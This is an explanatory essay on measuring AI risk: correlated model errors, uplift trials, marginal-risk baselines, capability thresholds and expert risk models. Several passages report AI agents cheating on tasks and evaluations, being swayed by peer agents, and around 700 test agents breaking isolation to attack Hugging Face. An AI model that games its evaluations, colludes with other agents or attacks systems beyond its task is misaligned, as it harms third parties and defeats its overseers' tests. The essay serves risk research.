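| 0.1 | 50 | 69 |
| 1 | 50 | 218 |

A correlation of 0.01 would be very hard to notice by looking at pairs of claims, yet it more than triples the standard deviation.

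If each error costs £100 and has no other consequences, the office loses an average of £5,000 a day in every row, so it doesn't matter whether errors happen together. It does matter when the damage grows faster than the number of errors. Suppose the staff can find and repair up to 100 errors a day. If errors are independent, they will repair practically all of them. If all the decisions fail together, 900 people are left with the wrong decision after each bad day, an average of 45 a day, even though the error rate is 5% in both cases.

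Correlated errors can also affect the same person repeatedly. If ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants, independently of one another, a good applicant who applies to all ten has about a one in ten million chance of being rejected by every one. If all ten use the same program and it makes the same decision each time, the chance is one in five.

### How often models make the same mistake

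Using several models won't help much if they all make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. If two models picked at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question, they would agree a third of the time. Two related models from Meta gave the same answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, did so on 99.9%. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, so better models won't necessarily give more independent second opinions.

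An older study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), looked at the 160 problems, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models got wrong. Each problem had nine wrong answers. If the models had guessed at random among these, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. The actual share varied across problems and was spread fairly evenly between 23% and 100%.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5%. If each model had an independent 80% chance of being right, a majority of 15 would be right 99.6% of the time. At least one model got the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but a user cannot tell which one.

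A user who compares two models' answers and looks more closely when they differ will catch errors on only about 13% of the questions that both get wrong, because the models give the same wrong answer to the other 87%.

These figures probably exaggerate how unusual AI systems are. People who write multiple-choice questions try to make some wrong answers tempting, and a wrong answer that misleads most models may mislead most law students too. We would need the students' wrong answers to know how much of the 87% is peculiar to AI.

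Misconduct can be correlated as well. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) tested whether AI agents would cheat after a message from another agent. When the other agent stayed silent, 62.9% of them cheated, but the rate differed sharply between models. The two Claude models never cheated under any condition, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini cheated in nearly every run. A company that used one of these models for all its work would see cheating almost never or almost every time, depending on which model it chose.

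DeepSeek's agents were in between, and the message strongly affected them: 78.3% cheated when the peer was silent, 98.3% after a message from a cheating peer, and 45.0% after a message from an honest one. Copies that can exchange messages can therefore go wrong together because they influence each other, as well as because they have the same training.

### Strange mistakes and fast ones

Harm also depends on which cases a system gets wrong. Earlier examples included networks that couldn't tell whether two shapes were the same, and a model with a 12-hour time horizon that occasionally failed very easy tasks. People make such mistakes too, but we usually expect errors on difficult cases and check those.

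Suppose that 200 of the office's 1,000 claims look difficult, and that a supervisor checks only those. If 40 of the 50 errors are among the difficult claims, as we might expect from human staff, 10 get past her. If a program makes its 50 errors evenly across all the claims, only 10 are among the difficult ones and 40 get past her. The program does four times as much damage at the same error rate. She could fix this by also checking a random sample of the easy claims, but only if someone tells her that checking just the difficult ones no longer works.

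Speed reduces the time available for correction. Suppose the office has a backlog of 40,000 claims and everyone has misunderstood a rule in a way that makes 5% of decisions wrong. Ten people who each decide 40 claims a day will have made about 40 errors by the end of the second day, when a claimant complains and the office corrects the rule. A program that clears the backlog in an afternoon will already have made all 2,000. The people had the same misunderstanding and the same error rate, but they were slow enough for someone to stop them. (The office could get some of this protection back by holding the program's decisions until someone has checked a few.)

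### One offender or 700?

Crime statistics can count human offenders because each is clearly one person. AI agents are much harder to count, since a developer can start thousands of copies of a model and shut them down the same day. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, imagines an agent that starts seventeen instances of itself to work on a network, and asks whether they are one agent or seventeen. The paper suggests looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires, but admits that these are hard to identify because two copies can behave alike while pursuing different goals.

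The question arose in practice in July 2026, when OpenAI ran a security test with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them began communicating on a shared message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test would score them. The test used several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased internal model.

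Counting each running copy gives 700 offenders, while counting by model gives a handful at most. Counting by goal might give one, since METR found that the agents divided up work and that some risked failing their own tasks to help the rest. But the agents also got into conflicts, and a few that were active at the time did not join the attack, which is hard to explain if they were a single actor.

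The choice of whom to count in the denominator makes as much difference:

| What we count | Rate |
|---|---|
| Attackers among all agents launched, if there were 20,000 to 90,000 | 0.8% to 3.5% |
| Attackers among agents that used the message board | about 58% |
| Attackers among the 533 agents already active on the board before the attack | over 90% |
| Attacks per series of tests | 1 in 1 |

The first figure would understate how willing the agents were to attack, because most of them never found the board and so never had the chance to join. The figure of over 90% would overstate it, because it covers only agents that had already spent at least four hours on a board they weren't supposed to use, mostly looking for ways to cheat.

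It would also be wrong to treat the 1,200 agents as 1,200 separate pieces of evidence. If they had decided independently, the 58% would be accurate to within about 3 percentage points. But they read one another's messages, and many were copies of the same model. With a correlation of $\rho$, their decisions carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. If $\rho$ were 0.5, then 1,200 agents would tell us as much as two. We would know a great deal about what happened that week and very little about what would happen in the next test.

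Counting the attack as one incident makes more sense for predicting how often such attacks will occur. Suppose OpenAI ran the test again with ten times as many agents, and 700 of them carried out another attack. The rate per agent would fall by 90%, but Hugging Face would be no safer. The number of agents does matter for estimating how large an attack could become and how much a defender would have to contain. When 700 people riot, the police record one riot and many offenders, and both numbers are worth recording here too.

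We can't tell from either number whether people would have behaved better. Human security testers would know that breaking into another company's systems could send them to prison, but some would surely have followed a crowd of colleagues in a less serious breach of the rules. According to METR, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, and joined partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

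### People share mistakes too

Human errors are correlated too, so a fair comparison has to measure how much more strongly an AI system's errors are correlated than people's. Doctors who follow a mistaken guideline will all give the same wrong treatment. The ape-language research that Summerfield and colleagues describe misled much of a scientific field for years, partly because the researchers shared hopes and had few safeguards against being misled by them.

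A shared fault in software also has an advantage, because its developer can correct it everywhere at once. Suppose a mistaken guideline causes 50 errors a day across a country's hospitals, and after authorities correct it, half of the doctors still following the old version switch each year. The hospitals would make about 26,000 more errors before the old guideline disappeared. If a program used in every hospital had the same fault, one update could end the errors that day.

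The update comes only after someone notices the fault, and shared faults can be harder to notice. A patient who gets different advice from two doctors will suspect that one of them is wrong. If both doctors consult the same program, they give the same advice and nobody checks the advice.

Some faults are hard to fix completely. *CheatBench* (2026), which measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks, found rates ranging from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. Telling the agents not to cheat reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. Updates can also make a fault worse in every deployment at once. On matched tasks, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less often than the newer GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, even when they had found an opportunity to cheat.

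## Added risk: what people can do with AI and without it

Many of the harms people fear from AI require a person who wants to cause them. Suppose a language model beats professional locksmiths in a written exam about locks. We couldn't predict from that result how many more burglaries to expect, because a burglar who consults the model may still be clumsy, and he could already watch videos about picking locks. To find out how much the model helps, we have to compare burglars who have it with similar burglars who have only the videos.

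*Uplift* is the change in what people achieve when they have an AI system, compared with similar people who don't. If a share $p_1$ of people succeed at a task with the system and a share $p_0$ succeed without it, we can state the uplift as a difference, $p_1-p_0$, or as a ratio, $p_1/p_0$.

*Marginal risk* is the risk with the AI system available minus the risk with the tools that exist without it:

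$$\Delta R=N_1\,p_1\,L_1-N_0\,p_0\,L_0$$

$N$ is the number of attempts to cause the harm, $p$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $L$ is the average damage from a success. The subscript 1 stands for a world with the system and 0 for a world without it. Uplift covers only the change in $p$.

Some organisations use "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND applies it to any improvement in human performance, while the UK's AI Security Institute applies it to help for people with bad intentions. OpenAI has used it for gains from one version of a model to the next. The word also suggests an improvement, although AI sometimes makes people do worse.

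### Marginal risk and open models

The idea of marginal risk became important in a debate about open models. Their developers publish the weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), so anyone can download and run the model. A developer can't take published weights back, see who uses them or stop people from removing the safeguards. But much of what an open model could tell a criminal was already on the internet.

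An early policy brief had recommended judging open models by the risk they add to closed models or older technology, as *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) recounts. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this recommendation into a method with six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
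2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Give evidence of what open models add to the risk.
5. Assess how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and judged the analysis incomplete in six. Those six studies couldn't show by themselves that open models had increased the risk, though they weren't necessarily wrong.

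Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two examples. They judged the marginal risk low for finding security holes in software, because attackers had used automated tools to do this for years and defenders could use AI for the same purpose. They judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but open models let people without any skill produce them and can be adapted to a specific victim.

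The conclusion about security holes dates from early 2024. It was based on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. AI agents have since attacked a real company without anyone telling them to, so a new analysis could well reach a different conclusion.

An open model's marginal risk also depends on what we compare it with. The risk may be large compared with a world without AI, but small compared with a closed model whose safeguards are easy to evade. Kapoor and colleagues allow both comparisons. They warn that their method isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh benefits against risks or cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

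A comparison made at release can also go out of date. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that users can later weaken an open model's safety protections by training it further. It adds that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give AI to some people at random and withhold it from others. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, did this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together model the production of a virus.

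One group of 77 people could use the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 people could use the internet, but AI tools were blocked. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use language models, and the staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

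The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

Other results suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. On one of the core tasks, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, though this difference could be due to chance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

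Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit is the same as before by coincidence.) They chose this analysis after low completion rates had left the planned one with little power, so it provides weaker evidence than a planned analysis would.

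Even this estimate is modest for models that had beaten experts on written biology tests. This may be because novices can't tell when a model is wrong. On one task the models frequently gave incorrect details, and the AI group requested the right materials no more often than the internet group. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), volunteers were similarly confused when an AI system invented details about the equipment.

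### What the trial can rule out

Only nine people completed the core tasks. If two more people in the AI group had done so, that group would have had the higher completion rate, at 7.8% compared with 6.6%.

Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish, far more than did. The confidence interval for the ratio between the groups extends to 2.62, so the results don't rule out even the improvement of about 2.1 times that the trial was designed to detect. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

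The trial makes very large effects unlikely. If 6.6% of novices can complete this work without AI, the top of the interval corresponds to about 17% with AI. The models of mid-2025 therefore did not let most novices complete it, at least under these conditions.

Those models are now more than a year old. The participants started with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and got GPT-5 only in the last weeks. Newer models may help more, and people may have become better at using them. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. The participants also had a fully equipped laboratory, so the trial doesn't measure whether AI would help someone set one up.

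Any trial of misuse has other limits too. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies. One pointed out that researchers have to pick one route to the harm to study anything at all, and that finding no uplift on that route doesn't rule it out on others. Researchers also can't recruit real attackers, so they use students or professionals, whose motives are different.

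Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested plans instead of practical work, which let them cover more kinds of threat, in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. The team, led by researchers at Amazon, asked non-experts to plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, either with an AI model or with public tools only. Experts graded the plans and confirmed a material uplift only for the radiological ones. This result can't be compared directly with the biology trial, because a written plan leaves out the manual work that most of Hong and colleagues' participants did not complete.

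### What if more people try?

These trials estimate how much AI changes one person's chance of success, but AI could also change how many people try. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people a year attempt some crime and 5% succeed. If an AI system raises the success rate to 7% and makes the crime look so much easier that 1,000 people attempt it, the number of successful crimes rises from 5 to 70 a year.

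| | Attempts | Chance of success | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| Only the chance changes | 100 | 7% | 7 |
| Only the attempts change | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| Both change | 1,000 | 7% | 70 |

The uplift per person is a factor of 1.4, but the number of successes rises 14-fold. Someone who knew only the per-person figure would expect two extra crimes instead of 65.

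The newcomers may be less able or less determined than the original 100. If only 1% of the 900 newcomers succeeded, there would be 16 successes rather than 70. This is still more than three times the original number, even though the average success rate would fall from 5% to 1.6%.

A randomised trial can't measure whether AI makes people more willing to attempt a crime, because the researchers recruit the participants and pay them to try. The biology trial gives a small hint that AI makes people more willing to start, since a larger share of the AI group began the tasks. But all the participants had signed up for a laboratory study, which is very different from deciding to commit a crime. For common crimes such as fraud, investigators could compare the number of attempts before and after a new tool appears, although other things would have changed too. No such record exists for a crime that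 almost nobody has attempted.

### The moving baseline

A control group that has "existing tools" gets more help each year as those tools improve. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two possible baselines. With a pre-AI baseline, the control group has only older technology, such as the tools of 2023, while with a post-AI baseline it can also use the most dangerous AI models already available. AI developers are inconsistent in their safety policies about which baseline they mean.

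Suppose that 5% of people succeed at something harmful with a search engine, and that each new AI model makes success 1.2 times as likely as before. The first model raises the rate to 6%, which may seem tolerable. After ten releases the rate is 31%, although each release raised it by only a fifth.

Small increases are also harder to detect. A trial needs about 8,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 6% at the usual 5% significance level. It needs only about 30 in each group to detect a rise from 5% to 31%. A developer that compares each model with the previous one could therefore run ten honest trials with a few hundred people each and probably find no significant uplift in most of them. A small trial comparing the tenth model with a search engine would probably detect the combined increase.

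The main argument for a post-AI baseline is that a developer controls only the risk it adds. If people can already download an equally capable model for free, a company that withholds its own gives up the benefits and prevents little harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that a fixed historical baseline could handicap a developer if others go ahead with weaker safeguards. It also recognises that a moving baseline can lead to "risk creep", and treats the choice between them as an open question.

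The argument is sound for a single company's decision if its release adds no risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, explains why a release may add some. Some harms, such as those from bad health advice, grow with the number of users, so a second unsafe chatbot can do damage even if the first is equally unsafe. One company that lowers its standards may also lead many others to lower theirs.

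The argument works less well for the industry as a whole. Suppose two companies release equally capable models in the same week, and either model alone would raise the number of successful crimes from 5 to 70. Each company can truthfully say that its model adds nothing, because the other is available anyway. Together the models add 65 crimes, but by this method neither company is responsible for any of them.

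The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* objects to marginal risk arguments on moral grounds. It says that "everyone else is doing it" is sometimes a good excuse, but that most people probably wouldn't accept it for putting everyone's lives at risk. It also argues that developers should be coordinating to avoid building unacceptably dangerous systems, and that normalising marginal risk works against this.

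A company deciding about one release needs to know how much risk its model adds beyond that of the models people already have. A government that can regulate every company needs to know how much risk all their models have added in total, which requires a pre-AI baseline. Developers could report added risk against both baselines, and they should at least say which one they used, as *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends.

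### Finding people who will work without AI

A pre-AI baseline requires people who are willing to work without AI, and such people are getting harder to find. METR ran into this problem when it tried to measure how much AI speeds up programmers.

METR ran its first trial between February and June 2025. The 16 experienced developers who took part listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although Fortune reported that the developers had expected AI to speed them up.

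METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It included 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the original developers and by 4% for the new ones. Both intervals include zero, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for the original developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

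METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true speedup was probably larger. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks in case they had to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Another completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

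Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can greatly change its result. Suppose that a developer submits tasks that would take 80 hours without AI, and that AI saves 4% of that time, or about 3 hours. She holds back one more task that would take 20 hours without AI and 2 hours with it. Across all her work, AI saves about 21 of 100 hours, but the trial would show a saving of 4%.

METR judges that only a minority of developers and tasks are missing from the study, which limits the bias, but the missing developers may include those who get the most from AI. METR's pay cut from $150 an hour to $50 probably also kept some developers away. Some who did take part worked on something else while an AI agent was busy, so they had trouble saying how long a task took. The change from a 19% slowdown to a possible 18% speedup therefore can't be attributed to better AI alone, though METR thinks AI was probably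 speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier.

METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay. It could also assign each developer to work either with AI or without it for the whole trial, so nobody could hold back particular tasks. But even fewer people might then sign up, and the trial would need more participants to detect the same effect. Studies of real use, such as those that count the code companies produce, don't require anyone to give up AI, but they can't assign it at random.

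Trials of misuse face a similar problem. Hong and colleagues kept AI away from their control group by supplying the laptops and blocking AI tools on the network, including the AI summaries in search engines. 4 of the 76 people reported using AI for the study. But the control group was using a version of the internet that most people no longer use. Participants who are used to AI may also do worse without it than people did before it existed, which would make the uplift look too large. One of METR's developers compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

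### What the guidance asks for

Researchers have started to agree on how to run uplift trials. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) covers general-purpose AI systems and includes advice on uplift studies. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* goes further, with 33 guidelines drawn partly from medicine, psychology and economics.

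Several recommendations address the control group. Researchers should specify and justify what it gets, give both groups the same interface apart from the AI, and check who used AI. The main analysis should keep everyone in their assigned group, even if some people in the control group cheated by using AI. The researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed also suggested an "amnesty" at the end of a study, so that participants could admit to cheating without penalty. They also wanted developers to keep the model unchanged during a trial, because one team had noticed a model starting to refuse requests after an update.

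Researchers should also register their plan and choose one main outcome before they begin. The guidelines recommend a standard form for claims that states the people and task, the type of AI access, the size of the effect, what the control group had and how long the study lasted. In this form, the biology trial's main result is that access to mid-2025 models changed novices' completion rate on these laboratory tasks by −1.4 percentage points over eight weeks, compared with the internet alone. The claim should also include the confidence interval. This wording makes the result hard to mistake for a finding that AI doesn't help people do biology.

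The guidelines' most demanding recommendation is a significance threshold of $p<0.005$, instead of the usual 0.05, for new claims about AI's effects. A trial would need about 320 people in each group at the usual threshold, and about 540 at the stricter one, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%. The largest trial of its kind, by Hong and colleagues, had 76 or 77 people in each group.

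A strict significance threshold makes sense for testing a company's claim that its product makes workers more productive, because it guards against false positives. In a safety test, a false negative may be much worse than a false positive. The stricter the threshold, the more often a trial will show "no significant uplift" for a model that helps attackers.

As a partial answer, the guidelines suggest considering an equivalence test when researchers claim that an effect is small or absent. The researchers decide in advance how much uplift would matter, for example a ratio of 1.5. They can claim that the uplift is smaller than that only if their results rule out anything larger. The biology trial would fail this test because its interval extends to 2.62. A developer would then have to say that it doesn't know whether its model provides serious uplift, rather than that it found none.

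Nobody has yet tested whether the 33 guidelines improve studies, as the paper acknowledges, and some teams will find them too demanding. Paskov and colleagues conclude that policy should rest on several studies with different designs, because no single trial can show whether a system is safe.

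## From test scores to probabilities of harm

An uplift trial estimates how much a model improves people's chances at one task. Anyone deciding whether to release the model also has to estimate how much harm would follow. That depends on the model's test results, but also on who uses the model, how often they try, what defences they meet and how much damage each success does.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

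The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a simulated company network, called a cyber range, in which an attacker needs 32 steps to take over the whole network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that this would take people 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

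Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. If the two versions of Mythos were equally good, a gap at least as large as the one between their results could occur by chance about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also completed a second range that the older one couldn't, so it probably is better.

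AISI estimated that people would need 20 hours to finish the range, but its evaluation doesn't include a human success rate to compare with the model's 30%. Experts might finish nine times out of ten, or they might fail as often as the model does. The result therefore doesn't show that the model is as good as a human expert.

The range also leaves out much of what makes a real attack difficult. The model starts with access to the network and isn't penalized for setting off alarms. The network has no human defenders or defensive software. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview is "at least capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it has access, but says it can't be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

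Defenders could greatly lower the success rate even if they had only a small chance of noticing the attack at each step. Suppose the chance of completing all 32 steps is 30% on an undefended network. If defenders had an independent 2% chance of noticing and stopping the attack at each step, the success rate would fall to about 16%. With a 5% chance, it would fall to about 6%. These detection rates are invented, but the calculation shows that a result from an undefended network is a poor guide to the success rate on a defended one.

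*AgentCyberRange* (2026), which tested AI systems on other simulated networks, gives some reason to expect a large drop. The systems completed a fair share of realistic tasks, but they were far from reliable over a whole attack, their results varied widely between runs, and they left warning signs when they faced defences.

Other features of the test could make the model look weaker or stronger than it is. AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, and the model did better with larger budgets up to that limit, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens might do better still. On the other hand, AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Completing a step by exploiting a flaw in the test doesn't show that the model could complete that step against a real company.

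Even so, the result is strong evidence that the model can complete the task, because three genuine successes show this almost as well as ten would. AISI can also compare models, since it tests them all on the same network. But nobody can infer from the result how often real attacks would succeed, or whether a model would attack without instructions. AISI told Mythos Preview to attack, and studies unprompted attacks separately. In September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra took part in unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

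### Thresholds in human terms

AI developers mostly deal with this gap by setting *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which they require stronger safeguards. They then have to determine only whether a model has the ability, not how likely the harm is. Many of these thresholds refer to people, such as what a model can do without human help or how much human work it can take over.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. The top level for cybersecurity is called Critical. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit previously unknown security holes "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when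 given only a general goal.

AISI's range couldn't show that a model meets this definition, because the simulated network isn't hardened. OpenAI relied on its own evaluations and on expert assessments. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then in development, was Critical. On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model to meet the threshold.

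Before the second announcement, when OpenAI could no longer rule out the Critical level, it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. This is a sensible way to use a threshold when the evidence is incomplete, because uncertainty leads to more caution. If developers only had to act after proving that a model was dangerous, they could use a weak test to justify continuing.

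The wording still leaves a lot to judgement. Two experts could agree on every test result but disagree on whether a dozen systems are "many", or how well protected a "hardened" one has to be. OpenAI also judges its own models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that an internal advisory group may review its decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The threshold may also change, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

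Anthropic has changed how it measures AI's ability to do AI research several times. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) included a benchmark of tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. In March 2025, Anthropic set separate thresholds for a model that could fully automate entry-level AI research and a model that could dramatically speed up progress. The criterion in Version 3, from February 2026, was whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

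Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant the pace of progress in AI capabilities overall. The difference could be large. If progress grows with the square root of research work times computing power, for example, doubling researchers' productivity would speed up progress by only 41%. Their productivity would have to quadruple to double the pace and reach the threshold.

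Judging whether a model has crossed this line requires a measure that can compare a year's progress in 2019 with a year's progress in 2026, and an estimate of how fast the field would have moved without AI. If progress doubles while developers triple their spending on computers, AI's help accounts for only part of the increase.

Anthropic has acknowledged that such judgements are difficult. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the research threshold then in force, but wrote that ruling this out required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, although its policy required one only for models that had crossed the threshold.

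An evaluator can hire and time experts to find tasks that take them two to eight hours, then test whether a model completes those tasks. The pace of the field matters much more for safety, but no laboratory test can measure it. Anthropic's newer standard is closer to the event that worries people, but harder for an evaluator to check before that event happens.

### Counting computation instead

Lawmakers can avoid these judgements by basing rules on the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act classifies general-purpose models as posing systemic risk if their training used more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic), and puts stricter duties on their providers. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) write in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that training computation has the advantage of being easy to measure and predictable early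 in development. But they consider it a very imperfect proxy for risk, and recommend using it only to pick out models that need a closer look.

The number $10^{25}$ doesn't correspond to any amount of expert work or any number of successful crimes. It also leaves out what happens after training. In AISI's tests, a model got further into the simulated network when it could use more tokens, although its training computation stayed the same. A developer can also improve a model considerably without building a new one. The second version of Mythos Preview completed a range that the first had failed to complete, and AISI warns that later versions of the same model can noticeably change its estimates of what AI can do.

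OpenAI has proposed another measure. In late 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how far AI should surpass human capabilities, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. They suggested basing the limits on *perplexity*, along with other evaluations, and described perplexity as their closest approximation of a model's IQ. It measures how well a model predicts text:

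$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens in the text, and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower perplexity is better. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8.

Perplexity depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, giving the whole passage the same probability. One divides it into 100 tokens and has a perplexity of 20. The other divides it into 150 tokens and has a perplexity of about 7.4, so it looks much better.

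OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports this, citing TechCrunch, and adds that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures because they come from the company's internal code.

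Perplexity is also an odd basis for a limit on surpassing people, because it doesn't compare models with people. A fall from 8 to 7 doesn't show whether a model has become better than a lawyer at law or better than a security team at finding an intruder. OpenAI proposes that the first threshold focus on how well people can monitor the models, which at least concerns people's ability to stay in control.

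### Asking experts for the missing numbers

A *risk model* tries to fill the gap between ability and harm with explicit numbers. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, describe one for attacks on large American companies by criminal groups. It has six parts:

1. the number of groups that might attack
2. how many attempts they make in a year
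3. the chance that an attempt gets into the company's systems
4. the chance that the group then develops and installs working malware
5. the chance that it achieves its aims, such as stealing data or money
6. the damage from a successful attack

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Murray and colleagues tested their method only on the fourth probability. Professional forecasters in another study had put it at 25% without a language model. Murray and colleagues asked how much a model would raise it for a group that had gained access to the model's full abilities.

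The researchers described the model's capability using five problems from Cybench, a benchmark taken from security competitions. Cybench records the fastest human team's time on each problem, which ranged from seven minutes to five and a half hours for these five. The experts assumed that a given problem was the hardest one the model could solve, then estimated the group's chance of success with that model. They had seven and a half minutes to read about the problem and write down an estimate, five minutes to discuss it with the other experts in their group, and two and a half minutes to revise it.

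The researchers invited twenty experts. Eleven accepted, and seven provided estimates for all the questions. The researchers then excluded two who had misunderstood what they were estimating. For the three hardest problems, the published estimates come from five people, three in Group A and two in Group B. These are their final answers:

| Fastest human team's time on the hardest problem the model can solve | Group A | Group B |
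|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% |
| 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70–75% | 38% |

Murray and colleagues conclude that the models of the time raised the chance from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve nearly all of Cybench would raise it to between 40% and 65%. The first range applies to models such as o1, which are long outdated. None of the five final estimates for the hardest problem falls within the second range. Three people put the chance at 70% or more, and two put it at 38%.

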